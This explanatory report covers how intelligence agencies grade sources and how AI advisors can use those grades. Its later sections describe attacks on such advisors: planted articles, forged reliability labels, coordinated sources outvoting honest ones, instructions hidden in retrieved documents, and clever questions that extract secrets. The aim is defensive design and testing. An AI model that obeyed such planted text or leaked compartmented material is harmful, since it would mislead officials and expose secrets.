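Irwin and Mandel argue that the code hides subjective judgement instead of guiding it. Two officers can give a source a C for different reasons, and the reader sees only the C. The wording of the grades does little to help officers choose between them. In the American field manual quoted in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, C means "doubts" and D means "significant doubts", and both descriptions say the source has provided valid information in the past. The manual does not say how many false reports make doubts significant. Irwin and Mandel also wrote a chapter on grading standards for the 2020 final report of SAS-114, a NATO research group on how intelligence agencies assess and communicate uncertainty.

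Users of the code have tended to defend it. More than 80% of Samet's captains blamed its problems on officers who could not apply it properly, not on the scales. That defence is weak, because when the captains had to fill in missing words from the definitions, they got only 64% right, and those with experience got only 71%. If trained officers cannot remember what the grades mean, improving the scales might help more than further training.

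A stronger defence is that people agree well about the order of the grades. When Samet compared how each pair of captains ranked the 25 combinations, the average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good enough for a duty officer deciding which of 40 reports to read first, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to combine two C3 reports into one estimate and so needs to know whether C3 means 40% or 80%.

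It is also partly sensible that the two grades tend to move together. If an officer knows nothing about a claim except who made it, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true. Samet uses this point to argue against having two scales, and proposes replacing them with a single probability that takes everything into account. The agency would still keep each source's record, perhaps separately for each subject, to help decide whom to ask next. In 1970, NATO analysts had argued for numbers because they would suit computers and mean the same in every language. Twenty-one of the captains favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

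A single probability, however, doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the source or from the information. Samet's captains gave A5 an average probability of 38% and E3 an average of 40%, but an analyst with an A5 should go back and ask how such a good source came to say something so unlikely, while an analyst with an E3 needs a different source.

Other proposals keep more detail. Irwin and Mandel would replace the fixed scales with flexible guidelines for each context, and they have drawn up questions for evaluators to ask themselves. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories. Kelly and colleagues discuss a scheme by Icard with nine categories, which combine three kinds of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate or false). It would distinguish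 the smuggler who lies from a villager who can't tell a tank from an armoured car, whereas the Admiralty code could give both an E. But an agency often doesn't know whether a source is lying, and nobody has yet shown that officers would use the nine categories more consistently than the code. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing such schemes with the code.

Until somebody makes that comparison, an agency can keep the letter and number, which its allies understand, and add a probability and one sentence of reasons. It can then check the probabilities against events. If an evaluator gives 100 reports an 80% chance of being true and staff later settle all of them, about 80 should prove true. If only 60 do, the evaluator is overconfident and can correct for it. This check is limited because many intelligence claims never get a clear answer, and the ones that do may be the easier ones.

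### The value of a second report

A probability also lets an analyst work out what a new report adds. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the neighbouring state will send a third battalion to the border this week, and an informant then reports that it will. From experience, the analyst believes this informant would report the move 80% of the time if it were coming. If it were not, the analyst believes the informant would still report it 20% of the time, through error, rumour or invention.

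In 1,000 weeks like this one, the state would send the battalion in 200, and the informant would report it in 160 of those. The informant would also report a battalion in 160 of the 800 weeks when none came. Half of the 320 reports would be true, so the report raises the chance that the battalion is coming from 20% to 50%.

A second source, just as good and independent of the first, then reports the same thing. This source reports the battalion in 128 of the 160 true weeks and 32 of the 160 false ones. Both sources therefore report it in 160 weeks, of which 128 are true, so the chance that the report is true is now 80%.

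If the second report merely copies the first, it appears in all 320 weeks, true and false alike. The chance therefore stays at 50%.

The same results are quicker to calculate with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 4 (80% divided by 20%), so one report makes them 1 to 1, two make them 4 to 1 and three make them 16 to 1.

| What the analyst has | Chance that the claim is true |
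|---|---|
| No report | 20% |
| One report | 50% |
| One report and any number of copies | 50% |
| One report and one from a source who copies it half the time | 60% |
| Two independent reports | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 94% |

Many real cases resemble the 60% row. Two journalists may each do some independent reporting but also talk to the same army spokesman, so the second article adds some evidence, but much less than it seems to.

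The calculation also shows why a source's letter grade can mislead. If the informant reports a routine event that already had an 80% chance of being true, the report raises the chance to 94%. If the informant reports an event that had only a 2% chance, such as a coup, the same 80% and 20% rates raise it to about 8%. A source can earn a B for routine reports and still be wrong most of the time in reports of rare events, which ministers care about most.

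### Circular reporting

Circular reporting, in which seemingly independent reports come from one source, often starts innocently. The attaché tells a journalist about the third battalion, and the newspaper attributes the story to "a Western official". An allied embassy reads the newspaper and mentions the battalion in a report to its own capital. That capital shares the report with the attaché's government, where an analyst has a cable, a newspaper article and an allied report. If the analyst treats them as independent, the chance that the claim is true comes out at 94%, but the evidence supports only 50%.

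Secrecy makes the problem worse. Agencies hide their informants' names even from one another, so two agencies may both be paying the same railway clerk without knowing it, and each may take the other's report as confirmation. One remedy is a small office that knows the informants' identities and tells analysts only whether two reports come from the same person. Analysts can then take this into account when grading the reports, without learning the informants' names.

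A hostile service can also fabricate confirmation. Suppose it wants the agency to believe in a third battalion that does not exist. It sends a false informant to the embassy, stages a telephone call that it expects the agency to intercept, and gives the story to a local news site. Three teams collect the reports, and none of the reports is copied from another. An officer who follows the rules could move the informant's report from 3 to 1, because other sources now confirm it. In Samet's experiment, captains gave a C3 report an average 60% chance of being true and a C1 report 87%. The staged call and the planted article could make the informant's report more believable by a similar amount.

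Comparing texts won't catch this, because the three reports share no wording. Analysts can ask several other questions before they write a 1:

- Who saw the battalion, and who only heard about it?
- Do the reports share a mistake, such as the same wrong name for the commander?
- Could one organisation have produced all of them?
- Does any of the evidence come from something that would be expensive to fake?

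The last question is often the most useful. A state can stage a telephone call for almost nothing, but a battalion needs fuel, food and somewhere to sleep. If satellite images show no new tents or fuel trucks for a fortnight, three matching stories should not outweigh the images. A state can fake tents too, but it has to pay for them and move them where other people may notice.

The agency should record the identifiers of the confirming reports beside each grade of 1. If staff later discover that an informant was false, they can find every report the informant helped to confirm and grade it again, much as they trace the answers that used a withdrawn document.

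### Deception through a trusted source

The letter grade is based on a source's past reports, so an adversary can earn a high grade by supplying true information. In 1944, British intelligence let Juan Pujol, a double agent code-named Garbo, warn the Germans about the Normandy landings, but timed the warning to arrive too late to be useful. The warning improved his reputation, and three days after the landings he told the Germans that the main attack was still to come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks, although other parts of the deception also contributed.

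An analyst can allow for this possibility in the calculation. Suppose an excellent source would report a planned attack 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If the analyst initially puts the chance of a planned attack at 20%, the source's report raises it to 69%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a hostile service controls the source and would have it report an attack whether or not one is planned. The report then raises the chance of a planned attack to only 45%, mostly because the overall chance of a false report rises from 10% to 28% when no attack is planned.

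A second source graded A does not solve the problem if the same service may control both sources. The analyst needs confirmation through a channel the service is unlikely to control, such as the fuel deliveries.

The agency can also look at what kinds of reports make up the source's good record. Suppose 20 of the ministry official's reports have proved true. If 17 were about promotions and parades that newspapers covered within days, a hostile service could have supplied them without losing anything important. The other three might have exposed a secret arms purchase or the location of a missile battery, which such a service would have been much less willing to reveal. When staff check each report, they should note beside it how willing a hostile service would have been to give that information away, and they should base the source's letter for military warnings mainly on those three.

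## Making the AI system use the grades

A grade in a document's record has no effect until software uses it. Ordinary retrieval ignores grades, so an advisor may receive a report from an E-graded source ahead of one from a B-graded source.

### Where a grade can act

| Use of the grade | What the software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Leaves out documents below a chosen grade | Loses true reports from poor sources |
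| Ranking | Moves documents from better sources up the search results | May favour a good source that says little about the question |
| Voting | Answers the question from each source separately and gives better sources more weight | Coordinated sources can outvote honest ones |
| Labelling | Puts the grade beside each passage the model reads | The model may ignore a true grade or follow a forged one |

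Excluding low-graded reports is the easiest method to build, but it can lose the most information. The smuggler in the earlier example was rated E for reliability but was right about the closed bridge, and a filter that removed all E sources would have removed that report. A filter that used both grades could drop reports graded E4 and E5 and keep the smuggler's E1.

Exclusion, ranking and voting follow fixed rules that staff can inspect. A label works only if it changes the model's answer, so staff have to test whether it does.

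### A score that mixes relevance and reliability

A simple ranking score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

Relevance and reliability both run from 0 to 1, and α (alpha) is the weight given to reliability. Suppose an official asks how many battalions are at the border, and the search finds three documents.

| Document | Relevance | Reliability | Score at α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
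|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted article about the battalions | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| News agency report from the border | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attaché's cable about army pay | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

When reliability has no weight, the planted article ranks first. The news agency report ranks first at any weight between about 0.23 and 0.62, and the planted article has fallen to last place by 0.5. At 0.8 the attaché's cable ranks first, although it barely concerns the question.

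In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this formula on six simulated sources. They filled the sources with Wikipedia documents and corrupted each source to a different degree, from 0% to 100%. All six started with the same score. The system raised a source's score when its documents contributed to a correct answer and lowered it when they contributed to a wrong one.

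When all six sources covered the same documents, the new ranking raised the accuracy of a small Llama model from 30.56% to 42.69%, close to the 44.24% that plain ranking achieved with clean documents. A second scoring method, which requires known answers, reached 49.90%. But when each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 28.74% to 30.60% with the first method and 29.90% with the second. Lu and colleagues explain that the ranking then favoured irrelevant documents from the best source.

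A government's collection is more like the second case, because an attaché, a railway clerk and a newspaper have different information. An agency also rarely gets the feedback that this system learns from, since many intelligence questions are never clearly answered.

Putting too much weight on reliability lowered accuracy even when the sources overlapped. With α at 1, relevance no longer affected the final ranking, and accuracy fell to about 34%. That was still better than plain ranking, but the system did worse than plain ranking when it consulted only one source per question.

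Another option is to multiply relevance by reliability, so that an irrelevant document scores close to zero however good its source. In the border example, this puts the news agency report first (0.56), the cable second (0.38) and the planted article last (0.19). *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this method on 120 health documents, ten of them hostile. It gave each type of source a fixed reliability, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.40 for users' posts. Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

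The method did much less to keep out the hostile documents. They took 16 of the 50 top places under plain ranking and 14 under the new ranking. Four questions improved, four stayed the same and two got worse, each with two hostile documents in the top five instead of one. This can happen when the new score pushes down a harmless document from a poor source and a hostile one takes its place. Ten questions are too few to show how often results would get worse, but the hostile documents were all accurately labelled as low-quality, which should have made them easy to push down.

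### Estimating reliability without human graders

Staff cannot grade thousands of websites by hand. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, proposed estimating reliability by comparing the sources with one another over many questions:

1. Write questions that the sources' documents should be able to answer, and give every source the same weight.
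2. Answer each question from each source separately, group answers that mean the same thing, and choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by how often it agrees with the chosen answers, leaving out questions on which it has no information.
4. Convert the scores into new weights, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, because it relies on independent sources tending to agree when they are right and to make different mistakes when they are wrong. To convert a score into a weight, the software multiplies the score by the number of possible answers and subtracts 1, so a source that does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero.

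The advisor then uses these weights to settle disagreements between sources. In one example from the study, two sources said that a television series would return in November 2018 and a third said November 2017. The weighted vote correctly chose 2017 because the third source had an estimated reliability of 0.89, while the other two had 0.26 and 0.32. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018.

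Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real people's claims, using Google News to check them. For one politician, fact-checkers had found 16.5% of the claims true, and the method estimated 17.5%. For a social media account that posts breaking news, it estimated 66% when the true figure was 73.8%. The method was less accurate on the account's individual posts than on the politician's claims because fewer other sources had covered such recent events, a problem that intelligence questions often share.

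Consulting every source requires the model to process a lot of text, so the researchers also tested a shortcut that uses only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, the shortcut cut the text the model processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78% to 76.8%. When the four most reliable sources were chosen without checking their relevance, accuracy was 68.9%.

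### How coordinated sources win the vote

Suppose five sources answer 100 questions. Two are independent and always right. The other three belong to one hostile service. It has them answer 80 questions truthfully and agree on a false answer to each of the other 20.

All five sources start with equal weight, so the false answers win those 20 questions by three votes to two. The software then gives the hostile sources a score of 100% and the honest ones 80%. With five possible answers, the weights become 4 for each hostile source (5 × 1 − 1) and 3 for each honest one (5 × 0.8 − 1). In the next round, the false answers win by 12 to 6. Further rounds give the same result, so the hostile sources keep the highest scores.

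If the three hostile sources had each told a different lie, the two honest ones would have won every question by two votes to one. Such vote splitting probably explains the study's most impressive result. With nine sources, the method held up well even when seven were right only 10% of the time, while simple majority voting got much worse once there were more than four such sources. If the seven had usually told the same lie, they would have won the first round of voting.

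An agency can make coordination harder by giving each owner one vote. The Pravda network would then have one vote instead of about 150. In the five-source example, the hostile service would lose every disputed question by two votes to one. This rule fails when ownership is hidden, so staff should also include questions they have already settled themselves and base part of each score on those answers instead of the majority's. These should be questions that a hostile service would have a reason to lie about.

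The weights also need regular updates. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source may suddenly publish many falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks its account. The source would keep its high weight until the next update.

### Whether models heed the grades they read

A model can identify the more reliable source and still ignore that reliability when it answers. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios. In one test, a source that had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports contradicted one that had been right in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. If a model always chose the source with the better record, the swap would change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

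| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The researchers did not treat either choice as correct, because the evidence left the matter open. But if only two answers are possible and the reports are otherwise alike, the version from the source with the better record is 87.5% likely to be true, since the other source is right only half the time and its report adds no information. A model that must choose should therefore follow the source with the better record, and an advisor should also report the remaining doubt.

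Irrelevant features can affect an AI system's choices more than a source's record does. Changing the order of the reports in the text moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, while swapping the sources' records moved them by less than one point.

Clear instructions helped some models. When the researchers restated each source's record and the other relevant facts after the scenario, the effect of a swap on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64.4 points. A similar model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 65 points. A smaller Qwen model never got above 0.6 points with any of the instructions.

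An agency can run the same test on its own advisor. Staff could take 100 pairs of conflicting reports, swap the grades and count how many answers change. If only five do, the labels have little effect, and the agency should rely on ranking and voting.

### Repetition and style

Repetition can overturn a model's preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. But when a table from a social media account appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 switched to the social media version. The second copy moved their preferences by an average of 30 points, although it came from the same account and added no information.

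Two accounts with identical tables had a similar effect, about 34 points. When the researchers printed the table once and named both accounts above it, the effect fell to about 6 points and the models still preferred the government. An advisor's software should therefore show each claim once, followed by a list of its sources.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. After this training, and with a similar instruction, a small Gemma model lost 79.2% of its bias towards repeated text and kept 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

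Zhang and colleagues found that repetition had a much smaller effect on one newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. Repeating a report moved the model's choices by only 2 points, while a report based on separate evidence moved them far more. The test scenarios state which evidence each message came from, which may have made the repetition easier to discount. Real news articles often don't say which evidence they are based on.

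Neither experiment shows how far good writing can outweigh a bad grade. Schuster and colleagues put their facts in plain tables to remove the effects of style. An agency could test the effect of style by giving its advisor the same false report with the same grade, once in polished prose and once in clumsy prose, and comparing the answers.

### Forged labels

A model that responds strongly to labels is also easier to deceive with a false one. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated each question with a sentence recommending a particular wrong answer. Of the questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to the recommended wrong answer on 41.1% when the sentence attributed it to "a subject expert", compared with 12.5% when the sentence attributed it to most people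 who had seen the question. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the rates may differ for an advisor that works through the evidence.

The researchers also attributed wrong answers to a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90%. This table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
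| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responds to the stated accuracy much as an agency would want, but a forger could exploit that by typing "90% accurate" into a document. GPT-5.4 is harder to fool but would probably also make little use of a genuine grade. Qwen often follows the source no matter how unreliable it is labeled.

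Models can also give a claim more weight because of where it appears. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models are particularly likely to follow a false claim when it appears as the official result of a lookup tool. An AI advisor may therefore trust a planted web page more simply because its own search tool returned it.

The agency should keep grades in its own database and have software look them up by document identifier. It should never take a grade from the document's text or from information the publisher supplied. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who could label a misleading document as highly reliable would escape their ranking penalty entirely.

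Even then, a report might contain the sentence "Source graded A1 by the ministry", and the model would read it alongside the genuine label. Software can send incoming documents that contain such phrases to the holding store. It will miss some wordings, such as "a source with an excellent record", so the agency should also apply the real grade in the ranking, where the document's text can't change it.

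### Models as graders

Asking a model to grade its own sources has so far produced little benefit. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

A model's stated grades may also differ from its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its choices showed. An agency that lets a model assign grades should therefore store the grades and apply them through software, instead of assuming that the model will follow them.

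In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a model to score the credibility of individual facts instead of whole documents. The system breaks each document into short statements, such as "third battalion – arrived at – border", and combines each statement's credibility score with its relevance. It outperformed existing methods on three sets of multi-step questions to which the researchers had added misleading text. This approach could catch one false sentence in an otherwise accurate report, which a grade for the whole document would miss.

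A model can check a statement only against what it learned in training and the text it has been given. Its training can't have covered a battalion's arrival yesterday, and may contradict a true report of a surprise attack. Human officers should set the credibility number for such reports, but a model can help by listing the earlier documents that support or contradict the claim.

### Turning letters into numbers

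Ranking and voting formulas need numbers, but the Admiralty code doesn't define any. If a developer sets "usually reliable" (B) at 0.85, two independent B sources that agree raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 97%. Samet's captains gave B an average value of 0.73, which would raise it only to 88%. An agency should use its own records instead of either figure. If its staff have determined whether 400 reports from B sources were true, and 300 were, the agency should set B at 0.75.

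The letter alone is also a poor measure of how likely a particular report is to be true. The captains' estimates put the smuggler's E at 0.18 and the ministry official's A at 0.86, so ranking by letter would place the official's false warning far above the smuggler's true report about the bridge. Their estimates for the full grades, E1 and A5, put the two reports in the right order. The software should use an evaluator's probability for the report itself where there is one, and the letter only where nobody has assessed the claim.

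Adding up reliabilities can also give absurd results. With the captains' values, ten D sources (10 × 0.36 = 3.6) would outvote four A sources (4 × 0.86 = 3.44). Hwang and colleagues use a conversion that corrects this. On a yes-or-no question, it gives an A source a weight of 0.72 (2 × 0.86 − 1) and a D source a weight of −0.28 (2 × 0.36 − 1). The software should treat negative weights as zero, because otherwise a hostile outlet could discredit a true report by repeating it.

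### Sources with no record

The F given to a new source does not correspond naturally to any number from 0 to 1. American guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes that an F does not necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, however, score unknown sources at 0.35, below blogs and users' posts but above AI-generated text at 0.30. On such a scale, a site that the agency has identified as AI-generated would score higher if it moved to a new address and became unknown again.

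A common way to handle short records is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

reliability = (true reports + 1) ÷ (all settled reports + 2)

A new source starts at 0.5. One true report raises it to 0.67, not to 1, so a lucky guess doesn't make a source look perfect. The railway clerk, with 18 true reports out of 20, gets 0.86.

On a yes-or-no question, a reliability of 0.5 converts to a voting weight of zero. A hostile service therefore can't win a vote by creating 100 new websites, but a genuine new informant can't influence the vote either. To avoid losing the informant's reports, the agency could reserve one of the eight retrieved passages for the most relevant document from an F source and have the advisor present it separately, as an unconfirmed lead for an analyst to check.

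## Keeping classified and unclassified material apart

A grade determines how much weight a document gets, but not who may see an answer based on it. If the defence attaché's cable about the two battalions is secret, the advisor should use it only when answering someone entitled to read it. The agency also has to keep planted web articles away from its secret reporting, and a system that protects secrets well may do this badly.

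### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

American government material is unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and a person's clearance is the highest level they may read. Governments also divide sensitive material into compartments, each covering a subject or source, such as submarines or the informants in one country. Someone with a top secret clearance cannot read a secret document from a compartment they don't belong to. Even within a compartment, the need-to-know rule limits people to the documents their work requires.

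A document's label consists of a level and a set of compartments. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains how computer systems combine labels. A report that draws on a top secret document about submarines and a secret one about informants is labelled top secret and carries both compartments. Its readers need a top secret clearance and access to both subjects. Four levels and eight compartments allow 1,024 possible labels, although one arrangement based on common military practice used only 21.

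### The rules for secrecy and integrity

The best-known rules for protecting secrets come from Bell and LaPadula, two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation. They published their first results in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), and they and others later refined the work. Under the rules, a program running on a user's behalf may not "read up" (open a document above its own level) or "write down" (put anything into a document below its own level).

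The ban on writing down guards against malicious software. In Sandhu's example, Dick may read a secret file and Harry may not, but Dick uses a text editor that Harry supplied. While Dick works, the editor copies the file without his knowledge and gives Harry permission to open the copy. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules the copy is also secret, so Harry still cannot read it.

People are exempt from this ban. An official with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter, because the government trusts them to leave the secrets out. A language model should count as a program, since an instruction hidden in a retrieved document could make it behave like Harry's editor. An advisor that has read secret passages should therefore not produce unclassified text, even for a user the government would trust to write it.

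These rules do not protect accuracy. Sandhu points out that they let an unclassified program damage a secret file by writing to it, even though the program cannot read it. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this problem in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He noted that protection concerns the validity of information as well as who sees it, and that security rules had so far dealt only with who sees it. His list of threats includes one part of a system supplying false data to another, and he compared such indirect attacks to poison in someone's food. Biba's best-known rules reverse the directions of the secrecy rules.

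| | Secrecy (Bell and LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | Its own level and below | Its own level and above |
| A program may write to | Its own level and above | Its own level and below |

Biba defined integrity as a system continuing to behave as its creator intended, which is different from a report being true. For an intelligence collection, an integrity level works best as a record of how easily an outsider could have invented or altered an item. A signed cable from an attaché would rank high and an anonymous post low, even if the cable were wrong and the post right, so the agency still needs the Admiralty grades to judge the claims themselves.

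Biba also proposed looser versions, which lecture slides from Purdue University compare by how much trust in the program each requires. The "ring" version lets a program read anything and relies on it to process bad input correctly. Language models are not reliable enough for this, because they sometimes follow instructions in the documents they read. The "low-water mark" version also lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's integrity level to the lowest level of anything it has read. This suits an AI advisor better, though it assumes that the program adds no errors of its own. An agency should therefore give anything a model writes a lower integrity level than a human report until someone has checked it.

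### One-way links

The secrecy rules allow a newspaper article to move from the web to a secret network because no secret leaves, but the integrity rules forbid the move if the network holds more trustworthy material. The secrecy rules forbid moving a verified secret report to a public website, even though the integrity rules allow it.

Many secret networks take in open-source material through a one-way link, also called a data diode. In a typical design, a transmitter on the unclassified side sends light down an optical fibre to a receiver on the secret side, and the secret side has no transmitter to send anything back. Even an intruder who controls the computers at both ends cannot send a secret out through the link.

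The link passes false articles as easily as true ones. If it carries 20,000 articles a day and one in 10,000 is planted, about 730 planted articles will reach the secret network in a year unless the agency checks articles on admission. The link also makes corrections harder. Suppose a secret informant reveals that a hostile intelligence service runs one of the news sites. Staff can delete the site's articles from the secret collection, but they cannot use the link to warn colleagues on the unclassified side, where the advisor will keep quoting the site. The warning may also be secret, because it could expose the informant.

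Each item needs two separate labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Sandhu shows that if an agency used one label for both, so that "secret" also meant "trusted", no information could move between levels, because the secrecy rules permit only upward flow and the integrity rules only downward flow.

### An answer from a secret report and an anonymous post

Suppose an official with a secret clearance asks how many battalions will be at the border by Friday, and the search returns two items.

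| Item | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The attaché's signed cable: two battalions have arrived | Secret | High |
| An anonymous post: a third is on its way | Unclassified | Low |
| The advisor's answer: two have arrived and a third is expected | Secret | Low |

The answer takes the higher secrecy level because it reveals what the attaché reported, and the lower integrity level because anyone could have invented the third battalion. The official therefore cannot send it to a colleague who lacks a clearance, and staff should not store it among the attaché's cables, where a later search could return it as trusted reporting.

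With two secrecy levels and two integrity levels, the combined rules give an advisor on the secret network these permissions:

| The advisor runs as | Secret, high-integrity items | Secret, low-integrity items | Unclassified, high-integrity items | Unclassified, low-integrity items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, high integrity | Read and write | Write only | Read only | No access |
| Secret, low integrity | Read only | Read and write | Read only | Read only |

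An advisor has to run at low integrity to read the anonymous post, and it can then write only to the secret, low-integrity part of the collection, so material accumulates there over time. Assuming passages are independent, if an advisor reads eight for each answer and 10% of passages are low-integrity, about 57% of its answers will include at least one and take the low label. Likewise, if 10% of passages are secret, about 57% of answers will be labeled secret. Officials soon learn to ignore a label that appears on most answers.

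Running the model separately on each kind of material reduces this problem. One run reads only the cable, and its report of two battalions is labelled secret and high-integrity. Another reads only the post, and its report of a rumoured third battalion is labelled low-integrity. Ordinary software then prints the two results side by side. If the official wants help comparing them, a third run can do so, and its output is labelled secret and low-integrity.

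Only a person should be able to raise an answer's integrity level. If a satellite image shows the third battalion's tents, an officer can write a new report based on the image and give it the image's integrity level. The post keeps its low label because the image confirms the claim but doesn't make the anonymous author any more trustworthy.

### One system per network

The simplest design gives each network its own advisor and collection. The Pentagon's networks already work roughly this way. Vincent reported in September 2026 that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the May agreements cover networks that hold secret data (Impact Level 6) and the most sensitive material (Impact Level 7).

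*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for going further and cutting the system off from outside networks altogether. The report, written for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, compares such air-gapped models with commercial models that users reach over the internet. A cloud provider can see every question its customers ask, and the questions alone may be revealing. Samsung employees leaked the company's source code by giving it to ChatGPT. The report also warns about prompt injection, hidden biases that could influence decision-makers, and laws that restrict sending data abroad. The Department of the Air Force's AI accelerator sponsored the work, according to the laboratory's record of the report.

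The argument for air gaps is strong for confidentiality but weaker for integrity, which Viggh and Tsagaratos also expect them to protect. If a document on an air-gapped network contains a hidden instruction to send the attaché's cable to an outside address, the model has no connection to send it through. But if the document contains an instruction to describe the troop movements as routine, the air gap would not stop the model from obeying it. Isolation also does not remove a bias that the model already has.

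Air-gapped systems still need maintenance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments. The company says the agreement excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. Under the agreement, OpenAI runs its own safety software, updates the classifiers that check for prohibited uses, and has cleared engineers helping the government. These arrangements help OpenAI enforce its terms, but each update brings outside software onto a classified network. The agency should check each update's source and test it like any other import.

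Giving each network its own advisor does not protect the compartments within that network. If everyone with a secret clearance can search the same collection, an analyst who works on shipyards can ask about informants. Separate systems may also share hardware, which creates a covert channel. A malicious program on the secret side can use up memory in a pattern that an unclassified program detects, and Sandhu reports that such channels can carry several million bits per second if nobody tries to limit them. Physically separate servers remove this channel.

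### Filtering retrieval by each user's clearance

A finer-grained method lets many people use one advisor but searches only the documents that the person asking may read. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how companies sell this to American agencies. For example, an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library of documents cleared for that analyst's work and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model running on secure servers. If the analyst asks about agents in China, the search returns nothing because the library contains no such documents, and the model never trained on them either.

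The details of the filter matter. Suppose the eight best passages for a question include five that the user may not read.

- If software removes the five after the search, the user gets only three passages and may infer from the gap that something secret exists. Other permitted passages that ranked ninth to thirteenth are lost as well.
- If software applies the filter before the search, the user gets the eight best permitted passages.
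- If the model receives all eight passages with an instruction to keep five of them secret, a clever question may get the secrets out.

Filtering before the search is the best of these options. The software must apply the same filter to saved conversations and stored answers, because an answer stored for a cleared official would otherwise reach the next person who asks the same question.

Several companies supply parts of such a system. Unstructured converts agencies' files into searchable form, Arize AI monitors the finished system for errors, and Ask Sage provides an interface used by 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies. The conversion step needs particular care because software that splits a document into passages must label each passage correctly. German's account relies mostly on people who run or founded these companies, and it includes no measurements of how often the separation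 fails.

An agency can measure its own leak rate. Staff could place a harmless invented fact in each compartment, such as the name of a ship that doesn't exist, and ask the AI advisor 500 questions about it from accounts without access. Any answer that contains the invented fact reveals a leak. If none does, the true leak rate for questions of that kind is probably below 0.6%.

German also reports that secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of each session. This protects secrets, but staff who withdraw a forged report would then have no record to search for the answers that used it. The agency can delete the text from the advisor's memory and keep a copy in a restricted log.

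Strict filters also hinder analysis. A report on Chinese missile sales might explain something the Iraq analyst has noticed, but the advisor cannot connect the two without breaching the compartment. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that a model given enough information to be useful "knows too much". One compromise is to give a small team access to both compartments and have its advisor search for connections. The team can then ask the owners of each compartment to release what the other analysts need.

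### When a label is wrong

A filter can separate classified from unclassified documents only as accurately as they are labelled. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of AI-assisted classification, to begin within six months. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the trial will use an Air Force system called ACME. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

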